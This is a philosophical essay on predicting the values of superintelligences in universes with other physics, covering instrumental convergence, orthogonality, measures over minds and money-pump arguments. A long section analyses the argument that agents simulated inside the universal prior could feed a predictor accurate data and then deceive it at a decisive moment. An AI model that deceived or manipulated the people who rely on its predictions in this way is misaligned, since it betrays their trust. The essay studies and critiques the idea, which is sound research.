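# Can the values of superintelligences be predicted without knowing their physics?

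## The question and the worlds used to test it

A superintelligence is an agent far better than humans at reaching goals across nearly all kinds of task. Philosophers and AI researchers have long asked what such an agent would want if people built one. A smaller group of writers has asked the same about superintelligences that nobody on Earth will build or meet, some of them in universes with other laws of physics. In the simplest version of the problem, someone learns only that a superintelligence exists in another universe, and she has to say what it wants. She doesn't know how it came to exist, or whether its universe has atoms, three dimensions of space, or anything resembling time as we know it.

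She could decline to answer, and that may be right. But she does know that this agent is very good at getting what it wants, and several arguments base a prediction on little more than that. How well they work depends a good deal on how much of our own physics they tacitly assume. A physically alien universe, meaning one whose basic laws differ from ours, is a much harder case than a distant galaxy with the same laws.

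### Goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives deliberately odd examples of final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. An agent with the pi goal might want a faster computer, but only to calculate more decimals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a superintelligent agent is not by definition wise or kind.

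Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number showing how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. Suppose the pi agent's utility is the number of decimals it computes. It can start now on a small machine and be sure of one trillion, or first build a larger machine, with a 90 per cent chance of ten trillion and a 10 per cent chance of none. Building first has an expected utility of nine trillion, so the agent builds. Its desire for the larger machine is purely instrumental, because the machine is not part of its utility function and only helps it compute more decimals. An observer who knew the options and the odds could have predicted that desire.

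Not every creature that acts has a utility function. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has none, because A would need a higher utility than itself. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on the possible norms of distant civilisations, raises the more basic doubt that the concepts people use to reason about radically different minds may be human-centred, and notes that writing on the subject tends to take rationality for granted. The definition of superintelligence above avoids part of this worry by requiring a system to be good at reaching goals. A system that steers towards no outcomes doesn't qualify, however intricate it is, so the question of what it wants does not arise. The definition doesn't settle how many of the impressive things in other universes are agents in this sense.

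### Naming a goal, giving odds, ruling goals out

The most ambitious answer would be a specific goal, such as knowledge or the happiness of every being that can be happy. A more modest answer would be a probability distribution over goals. This requires a measure, a rule that gives each universe or mind a weight, so that a goal's probability can be defined as its share of the total weight. The most modest answer would only rule out some goals.

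Ruling out values can be informative even if, as Bostrom's paper argues, nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom allows some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take up memory. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, so an observer should not expect to find many superintelligences with that desire. Neither constraint requires a full list of possible goals or a weight for each.

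How well anyone could predict a superintelligence's values depends partly on what values are. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out six views without settling on one. On the view most favourable to prediction, there are facts about what one should prefer, and most species capable of building intergalactic civilisations "or the equivalent in other universes" discover them and come to share similar preferences. Someone who knew those facts could then predict a superintelligence's goal, though not with certainty, since Wei Dai allows for occasional exceptions. On a less favourable view, there are no such facts, and reflection on one's own values is so sensitive to its starting point that drinking a cup of coffee beforehand could change the outcome. In that case, predicting the goal of even a mind in our own universe would require an absurdly detailed record of its past,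 though some goals might still be easy to rule out.

The same three forms apply to instrumental goals, which may be easier to predict. The observer in the pi example did not need to know that the agent cared about pi, because many other goals that require heavy computing would also have made the larger machine worth building.

### What the observer does not know

Three kinds of ignorance are easy to run together in the opening case.

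Someone who doesn't know another universe's physics doesn't know what exists there or how it changes, including whether anything is scarce, whether objects wear out, and whether influence takes time to travel. That universe's history is a separate unknown, and it can also affect values. Octopuses and humans live under the same laws but want different things because they have different ancestors. Someone could know every law of another universe and still know nothing of its history, including whether its superintelligence evolved, was made, or came about in some way we have no word for.

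Limits on computation are a separate unknown, even though they follow from the physical laws, because two universes can have quite different laws and the same limits. Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world described below, has a physics nothing like ours, yet a machine built in it can run any program an ordinary computer can. Limits can also differ sharply. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that minds under other physical constants or laws might have capabilities that are impossible in our universe.

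A dispute about the universal prior shows why this matters. The universal prior is a weighting that favours whatever a short computer program can produce, and in theory it is an ideal starting point for prediction. No program can calculate it exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* concludes from this that reasoners inside a running program cannot strictly use the prior or simulate anyone else using it. Anyone arguing about what such reasoners would do with it therefore has to specify which approximation they mean. A mind's instrumental goals depend on which plans are open to it, and an observer who does not know what the mind can compute does not know which plans those are.

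### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives at least three approaches to predicting the motives of a superintelligence. He had artificial agents on Earth in mind, so applying these approaches to the opening case takes them well beyond their original use.

The first is design. If the makers of a superintelligence can engineer it to stably pursue the goals they set, then one can predict that it will pursue those goals. This requires knowing who the makers are and what they want, and having confidence in their skill. The observer in the opening case has none of this and does not even know that there were makers. If someone assured her that there were, and that they were competent, she could conclude only that the superintelligence wants what they wanted it to want. She would still have to predict what the makers wanted, and they too are strangers to her in an unknown universe.

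Prediction by inheritance has the same problem. Bostrom's example is a digital mind copied in fine detail from a human brain, which might keep that person's motives even after others enhanced it to superintelligence. He is cautious even about this case, because the copying or enhancement could easily corrupt the original values. If we don't know the original, we can't predict from its motives, though we might reason from what evolved creatures in general tend to want. Bostrom suggests it would not be surprising if a random intelligent alien had motives related to food, air, temperature, energy expenditure, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and offspring. A member of a social species might also have motives such as group loyalty or resentment of free-riders. But much of that list assumes a world like ours. Air and temperature are features of particular physical settings, and predators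 and offspring require living things that eat one another and reproduce. Inheritance could still support some predictions if evolved minds had something in common under any physical laws. Whether they do is a substantial question about natural selection, which the opening case doesn't answer.

The remaining method of prediction uses convergent instrumental reasons. Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so an observer can expect many agents to pursue them without knowing those agents' final goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. According to Bostrom, this method becomes more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. That suits the observer, who knows only that the agents are highly intelligent.

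The route has two weaknesses for her purpose. First, it predicts instrumental goals but not the final goal. Even when the instrumental goals are known, Bostrom warns, an agent's behaviour may be hard to foresee, because a superintelligence could find plans that would never occur to us, possibly using undiscovered physical phenomena. Second, Bostrom says that convergent goals would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", but he doesn't specify the range of situations. He doesn't need to, because his readers share a universe with the agents he has in mind, but someone asking about all possible universes does. Situations in which resources are endless, or in which nothing can ever break, are ordinary in a universe with suitable laws.

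### Who has needed an answer

The question has come up in at least three bodies of work, none of which began as a study of alien minds for their own sake.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that agents who reason alike can benefit by taking each other's values into account even when they can never affect or contact one another. In his example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering has already reduced it to a very low level. She can either reduce it slightly further or do far more good by the standards of distant agents who care about such things as art and happy lives. Oesterheld recommends the latter, arguing that agents who think as she does will then probably also act on her values. The scheme requires some idea of what those distant agents value, and he claims only that we can get "at least weak evidence" of it, chiefly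 from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. His "multiverse" can also be a single, spatially infinite universe with our own physical laws, where such evidence is most likely to apply.

The question also comes up in work on the universal prior. Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops an argument by Paul Christiano that some of the short programs behind this prior would simulate whole universes with agents in them. Those agents might work out that their behaviour affects the prior, and so skew the predictions of anyone who relies on it, in a direction that depends on what the agents want. One objection is that agents with opposed values would cancel each other out. Xu replies that a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description, so one very simple universe might hold most of the influence over a given version of the prior. The values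 of the agents in that universe could then matter a great deal.

The last group works on the long-run future. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that if human civilisation spreads through space, it should expect to meet others doing the same, and that their values affect whether a meeting would lead to cooperation or conflict. Their values also affect how much would be lost if humanity never spread, since aliens might then fill the same region with things we would prize or deplore. The essay argues that simple reasoning can already narrow down what values to expect. One reader objected that a superintelligence descended from humans would, by definition, be better able to work this out than we are. That is a good reason to consider the question less urgent, but it does not show that nothing can be known now. In a 2024 draft, Bostrom asks more broadly whether the preferences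 of the most powerful minds in existence might amount to norms that humanity has reason to respect.

Not all of these writers need to predict values without knowing the physics. The aliens in *The (short) case* live in our universe, under laws we know fairly well. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, which examines Bostrom's proposal, explicitly sets the multiverse aside and assumes that the speed of light limits how civilisations deal with one another. Conclusions based on these assumptions may be sound and still not hold in a universe where signals arrive instantly.

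### Four test worlds

One way to find the physical assumptions hidden in an argument is to test it in a world where those assumptions are false. The four worlds below are illustrations invented for this discussion, and they leave out features of our universe that are easy to take for granted. They are not meant to show how common such worlds are.

**The Life world** follows the rules that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970 for his Game of Life. Space is an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time moves in steps, and all cells change together:

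- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

This world has no equivalent of energy. Three live cells in an L shape become a square of four at the next step and stay that way forever, while a single live cell vanishes. A well-known pattern, the Gosper glider gun, emits a small travelling pattern every thirty steps forever, without fuel. The rules also destroy information. An empty grid and a grid with one live cell both lead to an empty grid, so an inhabitant who knew the present perfectly could not in general work out the past. Influence spreads at most one cell per step.

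The Life world is still rich enough to contain computers, and in 2013 Dave Greene built a pattern in it that copies itself completely, including its instructions. If a mind can run as a program, one could exist in Life. Xu uses Life as the example of a simple universe that might give rise to agents, and guesses that its rules, a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading off a result might together take about 16 bytes to specify. Life also shows how little a complete knowledge of physical law can settle. Its entire physics fits in three lines, yet no general method can decide whether a given starting pattern will ever produce some other given pattern. In the discussion under *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, an essay about whether an intelligent machine could steer such a grid, one reader remarked that our physics has a few fundamental features that change the flavour of the question,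 and conservation of energy also came up. Life is useful for the question here because it lacks those features.

In **the abundance world**, any agent can immediately have as much matter, energy and computing as it likes, without giving anything up. Unlimited computing does not let an agent answer questions that no program could answer.

In **the indestructible world**, anyone can build new things beside existing ones, but no one can alter or destroy what already exists. Life without Death, a variant of Conway's Game of Life, comes close to this because its cells become live by the usual rule and then never die. A mind in the indestructible world would have to think by adding to itself, since it could not overwrite a memory or undo a mistake.

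**The no-barrier world** has no distance or protection, so any agent can immediately change anything anywhere, including other agents. This description is incomplete, because two agents may try to change the same thing in opposite ways at once, and a further law would have to determine the result. If an argument depends on what that law is, it relies on another physical assumption.

A failure in one of these worlds refutes a claim about every possible universe, but not a claim about most universes, because that depends on how much weight such worlds deserve.

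Bostrom's remark about the mind that wants to be stupid seems to hold in the Life world. Patterns there can break other patterns apart, so a clever enough mind could probably arrange to have its own machinery dismantled, which would leave one fewer superintelligence with that wish. In the indestructible world, the mind cannot remove anything it has already built. It may remain superintelligent indefinitely, against its own strongest desire, unless the laws at least allow it to stop adding new thoughts. Bostrom limited his point to minds that can modify themselves, and in some universes the laws of nature, rather than the mind's design, decide whether any mind can meet that condition.

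## What counts as a typical mind

We can check that most octopuses have eight arms by counting them. A claim about what most superintelligences want is harder to check, partly because they are far away. If they live in universes with different laws, we also first have to choose a measure, which means deciding what to count and whether every universe or every mind counts equally. The same facts can support opposite predictions under different measures.

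### Two universes under five measures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two universes exist. A 300-bit program can generate universe A, which contains 10^10 superintelligent minds that all want to prove theorems. Universe B needs a 400-bit program and contains 10^30 such minds, which all want company. An observer learns that a superintelligence exists in one of the two universes and has to guess what it wants.

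She might count each universe once, which makes the two goals equally likely. That result depends on what counts as one universe, so the method is less neutral than it sounds. Two Life worlds that follow the same rules from different starting patterns could count as one universe with two histories, or as two universes. The method also fails if there are infinitely many possible universes, because each universe's equal share of the probability would have to be zero.

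If she counts minds, B leads by a factor of 10^20, and she should expect the superintelligence to want company. She might object that a mind controlling a galaxy matters more than one controlling a pebble, and weight minds by their resources. Suppose a mind in A carries out 10^40 steps of computing in its lifetime and a mind in B only 10^15. The totals are then 10^50 and 10^45, so A leads by a factor of 10^5. This measure suits someone who wants to know whose values shape most of what exists, and it gives more weight to values that lead their holders to expand. It also needs a unit that makes sense in both universes. Energy won't work because the Life world has none, and in the abundance world an agent's resources are whatever it chooses to take.

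Finally, she might give simple universes more weight because she thinks they are more likely to exist, or in some sense exist more. If each extra bit in a universe's program halves its weight, A's weight is greater by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. If she also multiplies each universe's weight by its population, that factor falls to about 10^10.

| Measure | Universe ahead | Lead |
|---|---|---|
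| Each universe counts once | neither | none |
| Each mind counts once | B | 10^20 |
| Minds weighted by computing | A | 10^5 |
| Universes weighted by simplicity | A | about 10^30 |
| Simplicity times population | A | about 10^10 |

So the typical superintelligence wants company on one of these measures and theorems on three others, although the two universes are the same throughout. The last result is also less secure than its ten-billion-to-one lead suggests. B's larger population offsets about 66 bits of program length, because 2^66 is roughly 10^20, so B would have come out ahead if its program had been 60 bits longer than A's instead of 100.

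### The universal prior

The halving rule in the example comes from the universal prior, which grew out of a 1964 proposal by Ray Solomonoff. The prior is defined using a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If the machine's input is a string of coin tosses, the chance that the first K tosses spell out a particular K-bit program is 2^-K, and this is the program's weight. The prior probability of a piece of data is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it.

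No program may be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The formal version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) numbers all the candidate rules for generating data and gives each rule a weight of 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the rule's number.

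The prior's reputation rests on how well it predicts. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that if a mixture of this kind gives a predictor a weight of 2^-K, the mixture's total score on a standard measure of probabilistic prediction is never more than K bits worse than that predictor's, however long the data run. A long enough run of data therefore makes up for even quite badly chosen starting weights.

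The observer knows only that the other universe contains a superintelligence, and she will never receive data from it to correct her starting weights.

The universal prior also involves an assumption about physics. It gives weight only to what a program can produce, so a universe whose laws no program could compute gets none. This leaves out nothing real only if nature is computable, which Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. He is writing about our own universe, and we have even less evidence about others.

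### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an invented language, python^10, to show how large this effect can be and how it is limited. The language is ordinary Python, except that programmers must type every letter and digit of a command ten times, so a long program written out directly is about ten times as long. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, and quoted text is exempt from the rule. A programmer can type exec the long way, which takes 40 characters, and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks after it. This adds the same number of characters to a short program as to an enormous one.

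The invariance theorem generalises this. For any two universal languages there is a constant, c, such that nothing takes more than c bits longer to describe in one than in the other, because a programmer can always write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of the program. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) writes this as V(up) = U(p), meaning that machine V, given the interpreter u and then the program p, produces what machine U produces from p alone.

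The constant does not depend on the program, but it can be large. A shift of c bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^c. Xu reports that the shortest known programs for Conway's Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The longest and shortest of these differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, so the choice of language alone could change the weight of the Life world by a factor of about 10^217. In the example of A and B, a relative shift of 34 bits would be enough to reverse the result for simplicity times population.

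*The Wrong Razor* (2026) goes further and argues that, on any finite list of hypotheses, every set of positive prior probabilities is within a factor of two of a simplicity weighting under some code. Suppose someone has two hypotheses, A and B, and favours B by a thousand to one for no reason. She can give B a code word of one bit and A one of ten bits. Their weights are then 1/2 and 1/1024, each within a factor of two of the probability she wanted, and she can say that B is simpler. The claim that simple universes weigh more therefore predicts very little until someone has chosen a code for independent reasons.

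The usual defence is that the choice of language stops mattering as evidence comes in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), which is critical of the prior, grants that versions based on different machines converge as data accumulates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that prediction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine. This doesn't help the observer, who has no long run in which to gather evidence. One could also choose a language that suits our own world, and *Extending Universal Intelligence Models* recommends a bias of this kind for artificial agents that have to work here. But using such a language to estimate what exists under other laws would be circular.

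### Infinite populations

Counting minds has a further problem if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a universe contains infinitely many theorem-provers and infinitely many company-seekers. The proportion that wants company is half if a list alternates between the two kinds, but two thirds if it puts two company-seekers after each theorem-prover, even though both lists contain the same minds. One possible solution is to count the minds inside a growing sphere and see where the proportion settles. But it may never settle, and this method requires a notion of distance, which the no-barrier world lacks.

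In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi describes a common remedy, which is to give every moment of every mind a weight so that the weights add up to 1. In one version, a moment's weight depends on how many bits it takes to describe the universe and then to find the moment within it. The same rule can be applied to whole minds in the example. Picking one mind out of 10^10 takes about 33 bits, and one out of 10^30 about 100, so a single mind in A weighs about 2^-333 and a single mind in B about 2^-500. When the observer adds up all the minds in each universe, the extra bits cancel the size of the population, and A again outweighs B by a factor of 2^100. The smaller factor of 10^10 came from giving every mind the full weight of its universe.

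However, a mind near a landmark has a shorter address. A friend of Matolcsi's who accepts this theory remarked that humanity must have greatly benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because people near it are now easier to point to. Matolcsi finds simplicity weights intuitive for universes but "very wacky" for moments within them. He has no better replacement, and he thinks some such weighting is necessary because the total would otherwise be infinite again.

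### Agents who might influence the prior

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that agents in simple universes could skew the universal prior. Every step of his argument depends on these weights. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a camera will record, then makes an important decision based on that prediction. The argument has roughly five premises.

1. Some very short programs generate whole universes, and agents with preferences arise in some of these without anyone specifying them.
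2. Some of the agents discover that their physics is simple, realise that their behaviour affects the prior, and care about what happens in other universes.
3. They can find and control an output channel, meaning a place in their universe from which a short program would read off data.
4. They can work out which data the user of the prior has seen, reproduce them correctly, and then depart from the truth when the decision is at stake.
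5. The program for their universe and channel is no longer than the best honest program for the same data, or not much longer.

If all five hold, a good part of the user's prediction comes from agents who want something from her.

Xu's restatement makes the fifth premise seem less strange. To predict what a particular person will type next, a program could simulate her surroundings, the Earth, or our universe from its beginning. The third program may well be the shortest, since the universe probably had a simpler start than the Earth did, but it must also locate her keyboard in space and time. A fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If that universe is simpler, simulating ours indirectly may save bits, just as exec does in python^10.

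Xu estimates the size of a universe with agents at 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he guesses that the user already has at least a megabyte of information when she makes her decision, including the facts that the decision is important and that she is using this prior in this language. Every program that is still a candidate has to account for that information. Because the agents gain nothing by predicting well for people who ignore them, they can also concentrate on users whose language gives their universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes qualify, and that one decision in a thousand matters enough. Together these amount to 30 to 40 bits.

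One published bit count compares the honest and manipulative programs. Someone who lives for 80 years and takes in 10^7 bits a second collects about 10^16 bits of observations. An honest program generates our universe, perhaps in a few hundred bits, and then has to pick this person out from everyone similar, which takes far more. A manipulative program generates some other universe, using a similar number of bits, and also needs a code for the person whose observations it continues. The comparison therefore depends on how many bits each program needs to identify her. If only one person in our universe ever uses the prior, the manipulators can identify her with little more than the bits needed to specify the universe, and her prediction is unsafe. If everyone like her uses it, identifying her takes the same number of bits on both sides, and the manipulators lose their advantage. On this count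 the effect is real but minor, since nobody has a device that computes the prior, and the approximations people do use ignore programs too large to run.

Others deny that manipulators make up most of the prior. In the standard picture, the simulated universe sits on a machine's work tapes, and the machine writes its output on a separate tape that it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the universe, so its inhabitants can't have evidence about which of their actions end up there. If they suspect that someone is running them because their output has matched real data so far, the sensible policy is to change nothing. Agents who tried to send a message anyway would be acting on superstition, and it takes extra bits to specify a universe whose inhabitants hold the right superstition.

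Defenders answer that the agents don't need to know the channel. They can write the same message in a great many places and ignore the channels they can't control. The honest program has to specify an equally arbitrary spot, one camera on one planet, which adds bits to its length. The defenders' argument seems stronger to me on this point, though both sides are guessing how many bits are needed.

 

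*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* places the problem in the fourth premise. Agents inside a program can reason only about computable substitutes for the prior, so it matters which substitute people would use. A practical one has to return answers in reasonable time, so it would favour fast programs. It would give little weight to the agents' own program, which is short but extremely slow because it has to run a whole universe before it prints anything useful. The agents could then predict the effects of the substitute but not influence it, and they can't predict the effects of the true prior, which they can influence. A reader replied that influence often takes much less than a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust without building a copy of the government.

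In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) reconsiders his earlier scepticism about the argument. He had thought that the universal prior was a good standard for reasoning, so if it gives weight to being in a simulation, people should too. He now thinks it fails to account for the fact that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. It treats observations from the inside of a star as candidates alongside those of a robot or a brain, and a program that just models our universe needs extra bits to rule out places like the star. Agents who only want to influence decision-makers can rule out most such places without those bits.

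Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and offer a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants may have to coordinate with rivals elsewhere. They also can't intervene often, because moments with short descriptions are rare. As more moments pass without anything odd happening, the user gradually learns that she is not in a manipulated simulation. This could take many years, though, and the important decisions might come sooner. Wyeth concludes that the argument is not obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

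### What the agents would have to want

Christiano assumes very little about the agents' values. Some of them must care enough about other universes to spend resources on the project. Caring about other universes is also a condition for trade between them. Wyeth lists this concern for other universes among the requirements that might not be met, and suspects that it rests on a philosophical mistake. But it need not be common. If one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, the requirement adds about ten bits, and Xu stresses that a single simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough. Controlling the prior would be an instrumental goal for its inhabitants, who could want theorems, company or something no human has thought of.

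The argument assumes more about physics. An obvious channel in the Life world is a single cell that a program reads at regular intervals. In the indestructible world, the agents could choose when to switch such a cell on but never off, so they could send nothing more through it afterwards. They would need a channel that moves on to fresh cells, and the program that reads it might be longer.

A user who feared manipulation would need to know the agents' final goals to tell in which direction they would push. A review posted under Xu's essay describes a hypothetical science of "metacosmology", which would estimate how common various kinds of mind and civilisation are across simple universes. Matolcsi tells a story in which a superintelligent adviser makes a similar estimate. It concludes that human values are unusual and that those of a hostile neighbouring species are more common, so it recommends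 giving in to the neighbours' demands. Matolcsi notes that the adviser could have reached the opposite conclusion. Both texts suppose that a superintelligence has made the estimate, and neither shows how to make it. Xu himself warns that speculation about these agents' preferences is likely to go wrong. Knowing that their universe is simple helps little, because the laws of our own universe may also be simple and human desires are still complex.

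Even a user who somehow detected the manipulation would learn about an unrepresentative group. Suppose the theorem-provers of universe A care about nothing outside it, while the company-seekers of universe B want to influence other universes. Every manipulated prediction would then serve the desire for company, even under the measure that gives theorem-provers ten billion times the weight of company-seekers.

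## Whether reasoning alone fixes what a mind wants

Logic and mathematics are the best candidates for something that every mind shares, since no change in the laws of nature could make a valid proof invalid. Seven, for example, is presumably prime in every universe. If logic and mathematics also determined what a good reasoner wants, every sufficiently good reasoner would want the same thing. The observer could then predict a superintelligence's final goal without a measure and without knowing the superintelligence's physics or history.

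### What consistency requires

Coherence arguments are the most mathematical route from reasoning to wanting. Philosophers use them to try to show that certain patterns of preference defeat themselves. The best known is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth, which makes her preferences circular.

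Suppose she starts with a one-lump cup. A trader offers her a three-lump cup for it, and she accepts. He then offers her a two-lump cup for the three-lump cup, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers her the one-lump cup for the two-lump cup plus a small fee. She prefers one lump to two, so she pays if the fee is small enough. She now has the cup she started with and less money, and the trader can repeat the trades.

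If she knows the whole sequence in advance, she can avoid paying the fee. Working backwards, she sees that she would pay it at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and less money. She prefers three lumps to that, so she takes the first trade and refuses the second.

Gustafsson responds with a different sequence. The trader first asks for a fee to leave her with her one-lump cup. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for a two-lump cup, and if she refuses that too, he offers three lumps. She would accept the last offer, so refusing two lumps would get her three. Since she prefers two to three, she would accept the middle offer. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave her with two lumps, and she would rather pay and keep one. So she pays at once, even though she foresees all this and could have kept her cup for free by refusing every offer.

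Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend the axioms behind expected utility, though his argument for one of them, continuity, relies on something that is only close to a money pump. Even if he is right about all the axioms, they restrict only the form of an agent's preferences. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight ways to prefer one member of each pair to the other. Two of these are circular, and consistency rules them out. The other six correspond to the six possible rankings of the options, and a consistent agent may have any of them. Similarly, if one agent maximises the expected value of some function u, an agent that maximises the expected value of −u obeys the same axioms and has exactly the opposite preferences. So consistency alone doesn't determine whether an agent prefers pleasure to pain, or theorems to company.

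It is also hard to tell whether preferences form a circle without some view about what is worth caring about. The coffee drinker could insist that getting one lump after paying a needless fee is a different outcome from getting one lump after paying the same fee in other circumstances. If she divides outcomes finely enough, her circle disappears. Gustafsson rules this out with the principle that two outcomes count as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. That principle is about which differences matter, and the observer would have to apply it to a mind without knowing what that mind cares about.

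The money pump requires a series of possible trades, something to hand over, something to pay with, and preferences that stay constant throughout. In the abundance world, an agent can instantly replace any matter or energy it pays, so the trader would have to charge it in something else it cares about. In the no-barrier world, the trader can change the agent's cup without asking, so he may have no reason to trade. This doesn't refute Gustafsson, who claims only that agents with circular preferences would pay needlessly in some possible situation. But such situations must arise often to support the prediction that real superintelligences have consistent preferences because agents with inconsistent ones keep losing what they have.

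A superintelligence is by definition good at reaching its goals, so someone trying to predict its values can at least expect it to have something close to a utility function. But they would still have no idea which outcomes it prefers.

### Possible minds and common minds

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Arbital's reference article *Orthogonality Thesis*, which presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could exist to pursue any goal that is feasible to pursue. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that any difficulty in making it comes from the difficulty of the goal.

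In Arbital's main argument, aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out which plans produce the most paperclips, and they would still take care of needs like eating. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and reach the same answers. It would do science whenever that helped it make paperclips, so a lack of pure curiosity need not hold it back. It also wouldn't choose to replace its goal with a kinder one, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

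This makes the weak form very plausible, but the strong form is more open to doubt. Arbital reports that Paul Christiano assigns significant probability to only some goals surviving self-reflection in powerful agents with limited computing. For example, goals about the agent's own sensory input might survive while human-friendly ones do not. In the discussion under the article, Christiano calls 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality far too high, even if the claim only requires an agent with an unusual goal to be half as efficient as others.

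Neither form implies anything about how common any goal is. If 999,999 out of a million superintelligences wanted to understand mathematics and one wanted paperclips, that would be no evidence against the weak form. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people worried about AI tend to slip from claiming that unfriendly minds are possible to claiming that they are likely. A commenter under *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the possibility claim trivially true and notes that it doesn't make all goals equally likely. The observer wants to know which goals are typical, so only a claim about frequency can help her.

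The strong form of the orthogonality thesis comes closer to predicting a mind's goals if we add a measure that gives each possible mind a weight. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, reads the strong form as implying that an agent's program is about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal. Suppose one goal takes 20 bits to describe and another takes 50. If each extra bit halves a mind's weight, agents with the shorter goal outweigh agents with the longer one by 2^30, or about a billion to one. Complete independence between intelligence and goals would then make simple goals typical. But this holds only if minds come directly from short programs. When a mind arises inside a universe, its goal comes from that universe's history, and a complicated goal may need no extra bits.

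The thesis has exceptions besides the two mentioned earlier, goals too complex for their holder and the wish to be stupid. Bostrom notes that an agent might delete part of its utility function if storing that part would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Arbital excludes goals that contradict themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and goals that nobody could work out how to pursue.

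What falls under these exceptions depends on physics, apart from the contradictory goals. A goal that requires a search through 2^512 possibilities is practically impossible to achieve in our universe but easy in the abundance world, where storage also takes no resources. More kinds of final goal are possible in that world than in ours, so values there are harder to predict.

### Moral truths that hold everywhere

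People who expect superintelligences to converge on the same values often compare ethics with mathematics. Their argument assumes that some moral truths hold in every possible world, that any sufficiently capable reasoner finds them, and that finding them motivates the reasoner to act on them. If all three assumptions are true, superintelligences in every universe share at least some goals.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the classic version of this argument. Kant held that the moral law binds all rational beings, human or not, and that they may act only on principles they could also will as universal laws. One of his examples is a man who borrows money with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's plan could not work. The argument assumes a world where agents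 lack things and have to trust one another, although it doesn't rely on sympathy or any other human feeling. In the abundance world nobody needs a loan of matter or energy, so even if Kant's test applies there, it may permit and forbid quite different things.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. His preferences at that point can be consistent, but Parfit thought him irrational because the day of the week is no reason to mind agony less. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that some truths about reasons, like those of mathematics, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He expected people to agree about these truths if they reflected under ideal conditions.

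David Hume raised a difficulty for any attempt to derive morality from reasoning. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. In Arbital's example, "it is sunny" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless one adds something like "it is better to be warm than cold". On this view, logic and a complete knowledge of some universe's physics would not yield any moral conclusions. Realists, who believe in moral truths independent of our attitudes, can accept this, since mathematicians also start from axioms that logic alone doesn't supply, and many of them take those axioms to be true in every possible world. But realists then have to explain how anyone could recognise the right moral axioms.

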